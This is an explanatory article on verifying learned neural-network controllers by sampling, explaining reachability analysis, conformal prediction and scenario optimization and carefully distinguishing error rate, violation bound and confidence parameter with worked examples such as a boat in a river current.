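# Error rate, violation probability and confidence when a learned controller is verified with finite samples

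## How a learned controller is verified by sampling

A controller takes in a machine's current state and chooses its next action, such as how far to turn the wheels or how hard to run a motor. A learned controller is produced by training and is usually a neural network. Training can produce controllers for machines that have too many interacting variables for classical design methods, but it does not guarantee that they are safe. Engineers therefore test the finished controller, often statistically. They start the system from many randomly chosen states, let the controller run from each, and count the failures. From the count they derive a certificate, which gives an upper limit on the probability that a new random start ends in failure, together with the chance that this limit is wrong.

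### A boat in a current

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, test their method on, among other things, a simulated boat that is simple enough to follow by hand. The boat has to approach an island at the point (1.5, 0) and keep clear of two round boulders in a river. Its position is (x₁, x₂), with x₁ along the river and x₂ across it, and it moves according to

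x₁′ = u₁ + 2 − 0.5x₂²

x₂′ = u₂

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. The controller chooses u₁ and u₂, the boat's own velocity in the two directions, subject to u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, so the boat's top speed is 1. The remaining term, 2 − 0.5x₂², is the current. It runs at 2 in the middle of the river and drops to zero two units to either side. One boulder has its centre at (−0.5, 0.5) and a radius of 0.4; the other has its centre at (−1.0, −1.2) and a radius of 0.5. Each run lasts two seconds.

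A run is unsafe if the boat enters a boulder at any moment in those two seconds. Tayal and colleagues also want the boat to make good progress, so they give every run a cost, which is the boat's distance from the island added up over time plus the distance left at the end. Every starting state includes a budget z for that cost, and a run that exceeds its budget also counts as a violation, even if it misses both boulders. A starting state is therefore three numbers, two for position and one for budget.

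### Why exact computation stops at about six variables

Some open water is also unsafe, because a boat there can no longer avoid the boulders. A boat at (−1.0, 0.5) is in open water, 0.1 short of the first boulder. The current there runs at 1.875, nearly twice the boat's top speed, so the boat can turn its path at most about 32 degrees from straight downstream. Missing the boulder would take 53 degrees, so the boat will hit it however it steers.

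Reachability analysis finds every state from which failure is unavoidable whatever the controller does. The standard version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, uses a value function, which assigns a number to each state. Each steering plan from a state produces a path, and each path has a smallest distance to failure, with distance inside a boulder counted as negative. The state's value is the largest of these smallest distances over all possible plans. A negative value means that even the best plan hits a boulder, and a positive value means that at least one plan keeps the boat clear.

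The value function solves a partial differential equation that relates its change over time to its slope across states. A computer can solve this equation approximately on a grid of states, which avoids having to try infinitely many plans one at a time. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 101 grid points per variable, two state variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸, and six need more than 10¹², which fills several terabytes (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the work grows only in proportion to the time horizon, whereas each extra state variable multiplies it by the number of points per variable.

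Grid-based solutions are practical on standard hardware only up to about six state variables, according to Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. Their five-variable model of a car on a track uses a grid of about 159 million points. Even for the boat, which has three variables, a solution on a 210 × 210 × 210 grid takes about 390 minutes. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, consider three cars that must not collide. Each car has two position variables and a heading, so the system has nine variables, and a grid with 101 points for each variable would have about 10¹⁸ points.

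### Learned value functions and their errors

A neural network can replace the grid. In DeepReach, a method that Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, the network takes a state and a time as input and outputs a value. Training measures how far the output is from satisfying the differential equation at randomly chosen states and times, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. Training starts at the end of the time horizon, where the value is the distance to failure, and works backwards. The memory it requires depends on how complicated the value function is, not on the number of grid points.

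The drawback is an error of unknown size in unknown places. According to *ConDR* (2026), such a network recovers the exact value function only in the limit where its training error falls to zero over the whole domain, and training stops well before that. Wang and colleagues could measure the resulting errors on their five-variable car because they had the grid solution for comparison. A value function trained by reinforcement learning had a false safe rate of 1.45 per cent, meaning that it classed as safe some states from which no control could save the car. Two other learned functions had a rate of 0.00 per cent. For a seven-variable racing car there was no grid solution, so they could not compute these rates and instead sampled one million starting states.

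Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove without sampling a limit on the error that holds at every state. They use a solver, a program that searches the continuous range of states and times for a point where the trained network misses the equation by more than a chosen tolerance. If the solver finds such a point, they train the network further around it and search again. If the solver establishes that no such point exists, the true value lies within a known margin of the network's output everywhere. This is a much stronger result than any sample can give, but it requires heavy computation, and their worked case has two state variables, a position and a velocity. Sampling is more practical for the nine variables of the three cars, or for the 20 variables of a problem in which Tayal and colleagues steer five robots past one another.

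### The procedure

Lin and Bansal set out a procedure that later work follows closely. It starts from the learned value function, which also supplies a controller, called the induced policy. At each instant, this policy picks the action that raises the value fastest. Because the current's push does not depend on the controller's action, the policy steers the boat at full speed in the direction in which the learned value rises most steeply. An error in the network can therefore both assign the wrong value to a state and steer the boat the wrong way.

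The candidate safe set is then all starting states whose learned value is at least a chosen level δ. If the value function were exact, δ = 0 would be the right level. Because it is not exact, some states with learned values just above zero may be unsafe, and raising δ makes the set smaller.

The engineer draws N starting states at random from this set. No simple formula describes the set's shape, so the usual method is rejection sampling. The engineer draws a state from the whole range of states, evaluates the network there, and keeps the state only if its value reaches the level. If the candidate set fills 40 per cent of the range, 1,000 accepted states take about 2,500 draws. The discarded draws add little computation, since each needs only one evaluation of the network and no simulation.

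Each accepted state gets one rollout, a single run of the system under the learned controller over the fixed time horizon. The rollout receives a score, the smallest signed distance to failure along the way. Suppose that a boat's distance from the nearest boulder goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.35 as it drifts past. Its score is 0.2, and the run is safe. Another boat's distances go 0.5, 0.1, −0.05, 0.3. It clipped the edge of a boulder and came out on the far side, its score is −0.05, and the run is unsafe, however well it ended. The size of a score gives how close the run came to the edge of failure, and the sign gives the side. (Tayal and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that low values are safe and a positive score is a violation. They also fold the budget into the score by taking the larger of the budget overrun and the deepest intrusion into a boulder.)

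The last step is to count the unsafe rollouts, which gives the violation count, k. In one of Lin and Bansal's tests of the three cars, k was 731 out of N = 3,684,118 rollouts, or about one in 5,000.

### Independent draws, counts and ranks

Such a count supports a conclusion about new starting states only if the samples are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every draw comes from the same probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the candidate set. Independent means that the result of one draw does not change the probabilities for another. If a tenth of the candidate set is unsafe, two independent uniform draws are both unsafe with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the second start is instead a point right next to the first, the two rollouts almost always end the same way, so the probability that both are unsafe stays near 0.1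 and the second rollout adds almost no information. The boat's equations contain no randomness, so the starting state alone determines how a rollout ends, and independent starts give independent outcomes.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out that one family of methods requires only that the samples be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same samples is equally likely. Starting states drawn without replacement from a finite list are exchangeable but not independent.

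With independent samples, the count follows the binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Write V for the violation probability, the true and unknown probability that a new rollout is unsafe. The probability of exactly i unsafe rollouts among N is

C(N, i) × Vⁱ × (1 − V)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N rollouts are the unsafe ones. Take five rollouts and V = 0.1. The probability of no unsafe rollout is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The probability of exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, about 0.33, and that of two is about 0.07, which leaves less than 0.01 for three or more. So a controller that fails from one start in ten gets through a five-run test without a single failure more often than not. A clean record over a few runs is weak evidence.

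The count uses only the sign of each score, while a second method uses the order of the scores. Suppose that five rollouts have scores 0.42, 0.07, −0.03, 0.31 and 0.18. Sorted from worst to best they are −0.03, 0.07, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.42, and a score's rank is its position in this list. Take a sixth rollout from the same distribution. Before anyone looks at the scores, each of the six is equally likely to have any rank, assuming no ties. The sixth therefore falls below the worst of the other five with probability 1/6, and below the second worst with probability 2/6. These probabilities are the same for any distribution of scores, so the method needs no model of the controller's errors. Split conformal prediction uses this fact to set a threshold at a chosen rank and guarantee how often new scores fall on the good side of it. The number of negative scores, k, gives the position of zero in the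 sorted list. Here k = 1, so zero lies between the worst score and the second worst.

### What a sample can establish

Sampling can support a probability statement about new starting states from the same distribution as the sample, but it cannot prove safety for every state. Suppose that an unsafe patch takes up one millionth of the candidate set. A test with 300,000 rollouts would miss it entirely about 74 per cent of the time, and the certificate would still be sound, because its upper limit allows for patches of that size. But a boat that always set out from inside the patch would always fail. The distribution is therefore part of the guarantee. For a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantee with respect to the sampling distribution. Wang and colleagues note that a limit on the rate of violations need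 not cover the worst case. In exchange for accepting this weaker guarantee, the engineer gets a test that treats the controller as a black box and works with nine or 20 variables as it does with three.

Besides N and k, three numbers recur in such certificates:

- α, the error rate, is the nominal rate that the user sets, and it fixes how many of the worst samples may lie beyond the threshold.
- ε, the violation bound, is the upper limit on V that the certificate states.
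- β, the confidence parameter, is the probability, over the draw of the N samples, that the procedure states a bound that is false.

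## Error rate, violation probability and confidence are three different things

The error rate, the violation probability and the confidence parameter are easy to mix up because all three lie between 0 and 1 and are small in a good certificate. In a figure caption for the three-car test, Lin and Bansal use "confidence" for both 0.9, their 1 − β, and 0.99979, their 1 − ε. The first is how often the test gives a true answer, and the second is a lower limit on the share of starting states from which the cars avoid each other, if that answer is true.

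### A setting, a fact, a claim and a property of the procedure

The engineer chooses the error rate α. With N = 999 and α = 0.05, α × (N + 1) is 50, so the threshold is the 50th worst score, and 49 of the sampled rollouts score worse. If the threshold for the boat is 0.08, the engineer expects about 5 per cent of new runs to come closer than 0.08 to a boulder. With a badly trained controller, the same α might put the threshold at −0.3, and the engineer would expect about 5 per cent of new runs to go more than 0.3 deep into a boulder. So α = 0.05 alone is not evidence that a controller is safe. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that the engineer must fix α before seeing the data. Some researchers instead compute it from the violation count, but this is disputed.

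Once the engineer has fixed the controller, the threshold and the distribution of starting states, the violation probability V has one definite but unknown value. More rollouts improve the estimate of V but do not change V. Retraining the controller or drawing starting states from a different stretch of the river can change it.

What counts as a violation depends on the method. An engineer who counts unsafe runs wants to know the probability that a new run is unsafe. An engineer who ranks scores and sets a threshold wants to know the probability that a new run scores below that threshold. Coppola and Mazo (2025) distinguish these problems in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. The first calls for an interval that contains an unknown probability, and the second calls for a set of scores that is likely to contain the next one. If the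 threshold is zero or higher, the second probability is an upper limit on the first, because every unsafe run, meaning one that enters a boulder, has a negative score and so falls below the threshold.

The violation bound is the claim that V is at most ε, and it is either true or false. In Lin and Bansal's three-car test, the observed share of unsafe rollouts is about 0.000198. For β = 0.1 they give ε = 0.00021, slightly above the observed share in case the sample contained unusually few unsafe rollouts. V could be above or below the observed share, and if the sample contained few enough unsafe rollouts, V is also above 0.00021.

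The confidence parameter β is a property of the procedure, meaning the whole recipe from drawing the samples to stating the bound. Suppose that someone repeated this recipe again and again with fresh samples. In some repetitions the stated bound would be false, and β is an upper limit on the share of such repetitions in the long run. In symbols,

Pᴺ(V > ε) ≤ β

where Pᴺ is the probability over the draw of the N samples. The formula contains two layers of probability, because V is itself a probability, over new rollouts. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct". The "approximately" refers to ε and the "probably" to 1 − β.

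Which of these numbers the engineer chooses, and which the data supply, varies with the method. Dietrich and colleagues compare three:

- In the holdout method, which is the counting procedure, the engineer chooses N and β, counts the violations and calculates ε.
- In split conformal prediction, the engineer chooses N, α and β and calculates the threshold.
- In scenario optimization, which solves a design problem on sampled constraints and may discard some of them, the engineer chooses N, ε and β and calculates how many samples to discard.

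In the holdout method, the engineer fixes the candidate safe set before drawing the samples, so V stays the same from one draw to the next while ε changes with the count. In split conformal prediction, the threshold comes from the samples, so a new draw changes both the threshold and V.

### Average and sample-conditional guarantees

Suppose many engineers test the same boat. Each draws 999 starting states, sets α = 0.05 and takes the 50th worst score as the threshold. Their thresholds differ because their samples differ. An engineer whose sample happens to contain few bad runs gets a threshold that is too high, perhaps 0.10 where 0.08 would have been right, and more than 5 per cent of new runs score below it. If the sample is unusually bad, the threshold is too low and fewer than 5 per cent of new runs score below it.

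Averaged over all the engineers, the violation probability is at most 5 per cent. This average guarantee follows from the rank argument alone, since 50 of the 1,000 possible ranks of a new score lie below the threshold. Yet a little under half of the engineers have a threshold whose true violation probability is above 5 per cent, and no engineer can tell from their own sample whether they are in that group.

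With a sample-conditional guarantee, at most a share β of the engineers get a threshold for which V exceeds ε. To obtain this guarantee, the engineers can either keep the 50th worst score and claim an ε larger than 0.05, or keep ε = 0.05 and choose a smaller α, which moves the threshold to, say, the 35th worst score. Either way, α is smaller than ε. An engineer who sets α = ε has only the average guarantee.

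*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) drew this distinction for conformal prediction, under the names unconditional and training-conditional validity. Vovk proved that the ordinary method gives a sample-conditional guarantee with no change to how it sets the threshold, provided the engineer claims a suitably larger bound. He also noted that standard statistical tools such as cross-validation estimate the average error decently but the error for one particular sample poorly.

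Which guarantee matters depends on how often the engineer recalibrates, that is, draws new samples and sets the threshold again. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the average guarantee presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, whereas a hospital calibrates once and then treats many patients. They trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, and used conformal prediction to produce sets of labels that should contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. They then calibrated it repeatedly on separate small samples and measured how often the label sets were right each time. With samples of ten, the average over all calibrations was above 90 per cent, as the theory predicts, but 19 per cent of the calibrations gave less than 85 per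 cent. With ten samples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the worst score, so one unusual image can move it a long way. With 200 samples, the shortfalls below 85 per cent disappeared. The same argument applies to controllers, since an engineer who certifies a boat once and then launches it also relies on a single calibration.

An average guarantee does imply something about single samples, though not much. If V averages at most α, then V can exceed ε in at most a share α/ε of the draws, since otherwise those draws alone would push the average above α. With α = 0.05, at most half of the engineers can have a violation probability above 10 per cent. To get ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05 by this route, an engineer would have to set α = 0.0025. The beta distribution, which describes exactly how V varies between sample sets, allows a much less strict setting. (Adaptive methods, which keep adjusting the threshold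 during use, give yet another kind of guarantee, about the share of violations in the long run.)

### Testing the guarantee by redrawing the samples

Lindemann and colleagues describe a different experiment for testing each guarantee. To test an average guarantee, the engineer draws a calibration set and one new score, checks whether the score satisfies the threshold, and repeats this with a new calibration set each time. The share of successes should approach 1 − α. To test a sample-conditional guarantee, the engineer draws many new scores for each calibration set, computes the success rate for each set, and looks at how these rates are distributed.

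Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, ran the second kind of test on a simulated car that follows another car. Their controller relies on a threshold from samples in the same way, though it is not a neural network. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe, and here it combines the gap between the cars with the difference in their speeds. A safety filter limits the following car's acceleration so that the function stays above zero. The limit depends on how hard the leading car might brake, which is unknown, so the controller uses a threshold computed from 10,000 samples of that car's acceleration.

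The target was that the car should stay safe over the next ten time steps with probability at least 0.8, with a confidence of at least 85 per cent. Ten steps with an equal chance of success each have to succeed 97.8 per cent of the time for the whole window to reach 0.8, which leaves a violation probability of about 2.2 per cent per step. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of setting the threshold. The average version sets α to those 2.2 per cent. The sample-conditional version first subtracts a correction that Vovk had derived,

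√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

Lee and colleagues divide the permitted 15 per cent chance of a false bound equally over the ten steps, so β is 0.015 here. With N = 10,000, the correction is about 1.45 percentage points, and α falls to roughly 0.76 per cent.

They then ran 10,000 trials, each with a new calibration set that stayed fixed for 1,000 time steps of driving. A trial's coverage was the share of ten-step windows that stayed safe throughout, among those that started from a safe state. The sample-conditional version reached a coverage of 0.8 in 99.97 per cent of trials, against the required 85 per cent. The average version reached it in only 52.23 per cent.

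The second figure resembles the result of the thought experiment, but it is not a clean measurement of it, because a trial of 1,000 steps is short enough that its measured coverage varies by chance even if the threshold is exactly right. By a rough calculation, this variation is about three times the variation from the calibration sets, because each trial has ten times as many calibration samples as time steps. About half of the trials would have missed the target even with perfect calibration sets. The experiment does show that aiming exactly at the target leaves no margin for either source of variation.

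The margin makes the controller more cautious. On average, the sample-conditional version allowed for braking of up to 2.10 m/s² by the leading car, against 1.56 m/s² for the average version, so the following car's maximum acceleration was 0.54 m/s² lower. Designing for the worst possible braking, 8 m/s², would have lowered it by another 5.90 m/s². The large gap between 99.97 and 85 per cent also suggests that the correction is larger than necessary, and Lee and colleagues name tighter calibration rules as future work.

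### Two misreadings of β

β is not the chance of a crash. In their case studies, Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶ and look for a candidate safe set with ε at most 10⁻⁴. A reader who took β for the chance of a collision would think that one run in ten thousand trillion ends badly, when the certificate allows for one in ten thousand. They explain β as the chance of happening to draw an unrepresentative sample. Because this chance shrinks exponentially as N grows, they can make it negligible at little cost, which does nothing to make the cars themselves safer.

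β is also not the probability that this particular controller breaks its bound, given the data. The same distinction applies to ordinary confidence intervals. According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the procedure is random but the interval it has produced is observed and fixed, and it is not obvious how to interpret the interval from the properties of the procedure. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* states that a reported interval contains the true value either 100 per cent or 0 per cent of the time. A probability for the single case requires a prior distribution, an assumption about how likely the various true values were before the data came in.

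Suppose an engineer certifies that a controller has V ≤ 0.01 only if 299 rollouts are all safe. If V is above 0.01, the chance of 299 safe rollouts is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05, so β = 0.05. The engineer tests 1,000 controllers, of which 990 are bad, with V = 0.015, and ten are good, with V = 0.001. A bad controller passes with probability 0.011 and a good one with probability 0.74. On average, about eleven bad controllers and seven good ones are certified, so about 59 per cent of the certificates are false. If instead 990 controllers are good and ten are bad, only about one certificate in 7,000 is false, although the test and β are the same. β limits the chance that a bad controller passes, but the share of certificates that are false also depends on the mix of controllers tested.

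Even trained people often make mistakes of this kind. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers read that a professor had found a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and judged six statements about it, all false. One was that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Only about 2% of the participants rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. The questionnaire has critics, and one of its false statements, that "we can be 95% confident" of the range, is close to how many statisticians talk. But in other studies too, many participants took 95% to be the probability that the true value lies in the interval.

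### "Issued and wrong" and "wrong, given that it was issued"

The same distinction arises when a system can decline a task. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) builds controllers for a simulated vehicle from requirements in ordinary English, such as never to enter the purple region. A language model translates each requirement ten times into linear temporal logic, a formal language. The system groups translations that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by size, and combines the largest ones into a single strict requirement. It then either builds a controller that satisfies the combined requirement or declines to issue one. Combining more groups makes the controller more likely to do what the user meant, but harder to build.

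Bayat and Jungers use conformal risk control, with 300 requirements whose correct translations are known, to decide how many groups to combine. This method extends conformal prediction from errors to other kinds of loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system issues a controller whose combined requirement does not imply the intended one, and 0 otherwise, including when the system declines to issue a controller. The method guarantees that the probability of issuing a controller that violates the intended requirement is at most α. This is an average guarantee, with no β.

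With α = 0.15, the system issued a controller for 84.55 per cent of the 826 test requirements and a wrong controller for 13.49 per cent of all the requirements, which is within the limit. But among the controllers that users received, about 16 per cent (13.49/84.55) were wrong, which is above α. This does not violate the guarantee, which covers all requirements, including those for which the system declined to issue a controller. The two error rates are close here because the system seldom declined. A system that issued controllers for only a tenth of the requirements, all of them wrong, would also satisfy a limit of 0.15.

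At α = 0.10 the system declined every request, so its risk was zero and it was useless. Bayat and Jungers therefore report the issue rate next to the risk, and a reader needs both figures to work out how far to trust a controller in hand. (Their loss somewhat overstates the danger, because a controller can behave as the user intended even if the combined requirement did not strictly imply it.)

### The chance that the next run fails

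An engineer can still combine ε and β into a statement about the next run, provided that the statement refers to the whole process as seen from the start: draw N samples, set the threshold, state ε, then run the boat once more. With probability at most β, the sample is unrepresentative and V is larger than ε. In that case, assume the worst, that the next run is certain to be a violation. If the sample is representative, the next run is a violation with probability at most ε. Together,

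P(next run is a violation) ≤ β × 1 + (1 − β) × ε ≤ ε + β

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, uses the same step to turn a bound that holds with probability 1 − β into an average guarantee, but in a setting where some of the calibration data are corrupt.

With Lin and Bansal's values, ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the sum ε + β is practically equal to ε. In the car-following test, where ε = 0.2 and β = 0.15, β matters much more. The chance that a ten-step window fails is 0.32 by the formula and 0.35 by the simple sum. Both figures are pessimistic, because a somewhat unrepresentative sample usually puts V only a little above ε, not at 1. An engineer who has fixed α in advance does not need the sum, since the average guarantee already limits the chance to α. The sum is useful for certificates that come only with ε and β. If ε depends on the violation count, as in the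 holdout method, the argument still works with the average of the stated bounds in place of ε.

Like the average guarantee, this result describes the process before anyone has seen the data. It does not give V, the probability that a particular boat, with its samples already drawn, fails on its next run.

### The same letters in different papers

Symbols differ between papers, so readers have to check them each time. The letter δ causes the most confusion. Lin and Bansal use it for the level that fixes the candidate safe set, Lindemann and colleagues for the error rate, Vovk for the confidence parameter, and Dietrich and colleagues for a single sampled state. Vovk writes ε for the error rate and a capital E for the bound, as do Coppola and Mazo. Lin and Bansal use V for the value function. In the work of Lee and colleagues, α sets how fast the barrier function may fall towards zero and is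 unrelated to errors.

| Source | Number of samples (N) | Error rate (α) | Violation probability (V) | Violation bound (ε) | Confidence parameter (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vovk | n | ε | no letter | E | δ |
| Lindemann and colleagues | K | δ | no letter | not used | not used |
| Lin and Bansal | N | α | no letter | ε | β |
| Dietrich and colleagues | N, K or M, depending on the method | α | V | ε, or α for conformal prediction | β |
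| Coppola and Mazo | N | ε | b | E | δ for prediction sets, α for confidence intervals |
| Lee and colleagues | N | δ in the average version | no letter | δ per step, ε over the horizon | β per step, β̃ over the horizon |

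## The equation that links the three numbers to the sample size

With N samples and an error rate α, split conformal prediction puts the threshold at the l-th worst score, where

l = ⌊(N + 1) × α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The next step is to find how often the violation probability V of such a threshold exceeds a given bound ε. The answer is a sum of binomial probabilities, and it is the same for every controller and every distribution of starting states. Papers that give dangerous runs high scores use the l-th largest score instead, and nothing else changes.

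### From scores to positions

Scores have different units and spreads in different systems, so the derivation replaces each score with its position, the probability that a new rollout scores below it. If a boat's score of 0.02 has position 0.03, then 3 per cent of new rollouts come closer to a boulder than 0.02. Nobody can compute these positions, because the distribution of scores is unknown, but the derivation depends only on how the positions are distributed.

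If the scores are continuous, meaning that no single value has a positive probability, then ties do not occur and the positions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A run has a position below 0.03 exactly when it belongs to the worst 3 per cent of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.03, and the same holds for any other share. The positions of the N rollouts are therefore N independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, however good or bad the controller is.

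A worse score has a lower position, so the threshold, which is the l-th worst score, has the l-th smallest position. The threshold's position is by definition V, the probability that a new run scores below it. So V has the same distribution as the l-th smallest of N uniform random numbers.

### Counting the samples in the worst share

V exceeds a chosen bound ε, such as 0.2, when the l-th smallest position lies above ε. This happens exactly when fewer than l of the N positions lie at or below ε, since if l or more did, the l-th smallest would be one of them. For the boat, V exceeds 0.2 exactly when fewer than l of the sampled runs come from the worst 20 per cent of all runs. The threshold is then too lenient because the engineer has drawn too few bad runs.

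Each sampled run belongs to the worst ε share with probability ε, independently of the others. The number of such runs therefore follows the binomial distribution with N trials and probability ε. Adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to l − 1 such runs gives

P(V > ε) = Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, l − 1

The engineer may state the bound ε with confidence 1 − β if this sum is at most β. The error rate α affects the sum only through l, the number of terms.

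Vovk proves that the sum always falls as ε rises, since a larger bad share makes a sample less likely to contain fewer than l runs from it. So for given N, α and β, there is one smallest bound that the engineer may state. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trying a value of ε, evaluating the sum, and adjusting ε up or down.

### Nineteen samples by hand

Take N = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (N + 1) × α = 2, so l = 2 and the threshold is the second worst of the 19 scores. The sum has two terms, for no run and for one run from the worst ε share:

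P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)¹⁹ + 19 × ε × (1 − ε)¹⁸

For ε = 0.1, the first term is 0.135 and the second is 0.285, for a total of 0.42. An engineer who sets α = 0.1 and claims that V is at most 0.1 is wrong 42 per cent of the time. For ε = 0.2, the terms are 0.014 and 0.068, and the chance of a false bound drops to 8.3 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, the engineer has to loosen the bound to V ≤ 0.226, more than twice the error rate α.

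The engineer can instead keep ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05 and choose a stricter threshold. With l = 1, the worst score, only the first term remains. It equals 0.014, well below 0.05. The table gives the same calculation for three error rates, all with 19 samples.

| Error rate (α) | Threshold | Samples beyond the threshold | Average V | Chance that V > 0.1 | Chance that V > 0.2 | Chance that V > 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
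| 0.05 | worst score (l = 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | second worst (l = 2) | 1 | 0.10 | 42.0% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | third worst (l = 3) | 2 | 0.15 | 70.5% | 23.7% | 4.6% |

### The beta distribution of V

The sum gives the chance that V exceeds any chosen ε, so it describes the whole distribution of V between sample sets. It is a beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1 that have two parameters:

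V ~ Beta(l, N + 1 − l)

V is close to a value v when one of the 19 samples has a position close to v, one of the other 18 lies below it, and the remaining 17 lie above it. The density of V at v is therefore 19 × 18 × v × (1 − v)¹⁷, which is the density of Beta(2, 18).

The mean of V is l/(N + 1). The N positions cut the stretch from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length, 1/(N + 1), and the l-th position has l gaps below it. If (N + 1) × α is a whole number, the mean is exactly α, and otherwise rounding down makes it a little smaller. This is the average guarantee again. The variance is

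l × (N + 1 − l) / ((N + 1)² × (N + 2))

For the 19 samples, V has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0043, so its standard deviation is about 0.065, which is large relative to the mean. The distribution is skewed, with a peak at about 0.056, a median of about 0.087 and a long right tail, which is why somewhat fewer than half of the engineers end up with a V above α. With 999 samples and l = 50, the standard deviation is only about 0.007.

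The exact law requires continuous scores, but the bound is still valid when scores tie. Suppose that the engineer scores every safe run 1 and every unsafe run 0, and that 5 per cent of runs are unsafe. With 19 samples and l = 2, the threshold is 0 if the sample contains two or more unsafe runs, and V is then 0 because no new run can score below the threshold. Otherwise the threshold is 1 and V is 0.05. V therefore never exceeds 0.1, although the sum gives a 42 per cent chance that it does. Vovk proves that, with ties, the sum is always an upper limit on the chance of a false bound. With continuous scores, it equals that chance.

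### The same sum from scenario optimization

Scenario optimization reaches the same sum from a design problem. The engineer may discard k samples and looks for the largest number q such that every remaining score is at least q. The best choice is to discard the k worst scores, which makes q the (k + 1)-th worst score overall. This is the conformal threshold with l = k + 1. The engineer fixes this k in advance, unlike the violation count, which is also written k.

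The general theory allows d decision variables instead of one. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved that for convex problems, those in which the constraints have no dents or separate pieces, the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1

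With d = 1, the factor in front is 1 and the sum stops at k, which is l − 1. So for a fixed α, the two methods give the same threshold and the same guarantee. The theorem requires the final solution to violate every discarded constraint, which always holds here because the discarded scores all lie below q.

The factor grows with the number of variables. For ten discarded samples it is 11 with two variables and 1,001 with five. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) shows how to remove it. One of its examples is finding the shortest interval that contains all the samples. The two variables are the ends of the interval, and the smallest and largest samples determine the solution. If the engineer discards both, solves the problem again, discards the new smallest and largest, and so on, the sum holds without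 the factor. In general the engineer has to discard samples in batches of d, the number of variables, so the number of discards must be a multiple of d. With one variable any number of discards is allowed, which is another way to see why the threshold problem has no extra factor.

### Where the result came from

The equation is much older than conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to 1940s work on tolerance limits, which are calculated from a sample and should contain a stated share of the population. Samuel Wilks published such limits in 1941, and Henry Scheffé and John Tukey extended the theory in 1945. Tukey later treated the N + 1 gaps between samples as interchangeable blocks and allowed the statistician to discard some of them. The share of the population in the remaining blocks follows a beta distribution.

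In 2012, Vovk extended this to predictions from a trained model. He keeps the training data and the model fixed, and applies Wilks's limits to the scores of the held-out samples. He also proves that the sum comes from counting how many of N uniform numbers fall below ε, the same argument as above. He then derives a looser bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, so that engineers can use a formula instead of a search. The formula adds to α the correction that Lee and colleagues used for the following car. With N = 999, α = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the exact sum gives a bound of about 0.062, while the formula gives 0.089. Another closed form that Vovk mentions, better suited to small α, gives 0.073.

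Campi and Garatti worked in a separate field, optimization under uncertainty, and had already proved the version without discarded samples in 2008. In 2010 they let the engineer discard awkward samples to get a better solution, and stated how this affects the violation probability. For years, their field and conformal prediction did not make much use of each other. Lin and Bansal connected the two for learned controllers by proving that split conformal prediction amounts to a scenario problem with one variable and ⌊(N + 1) × α − 1⌋ discarded samples.

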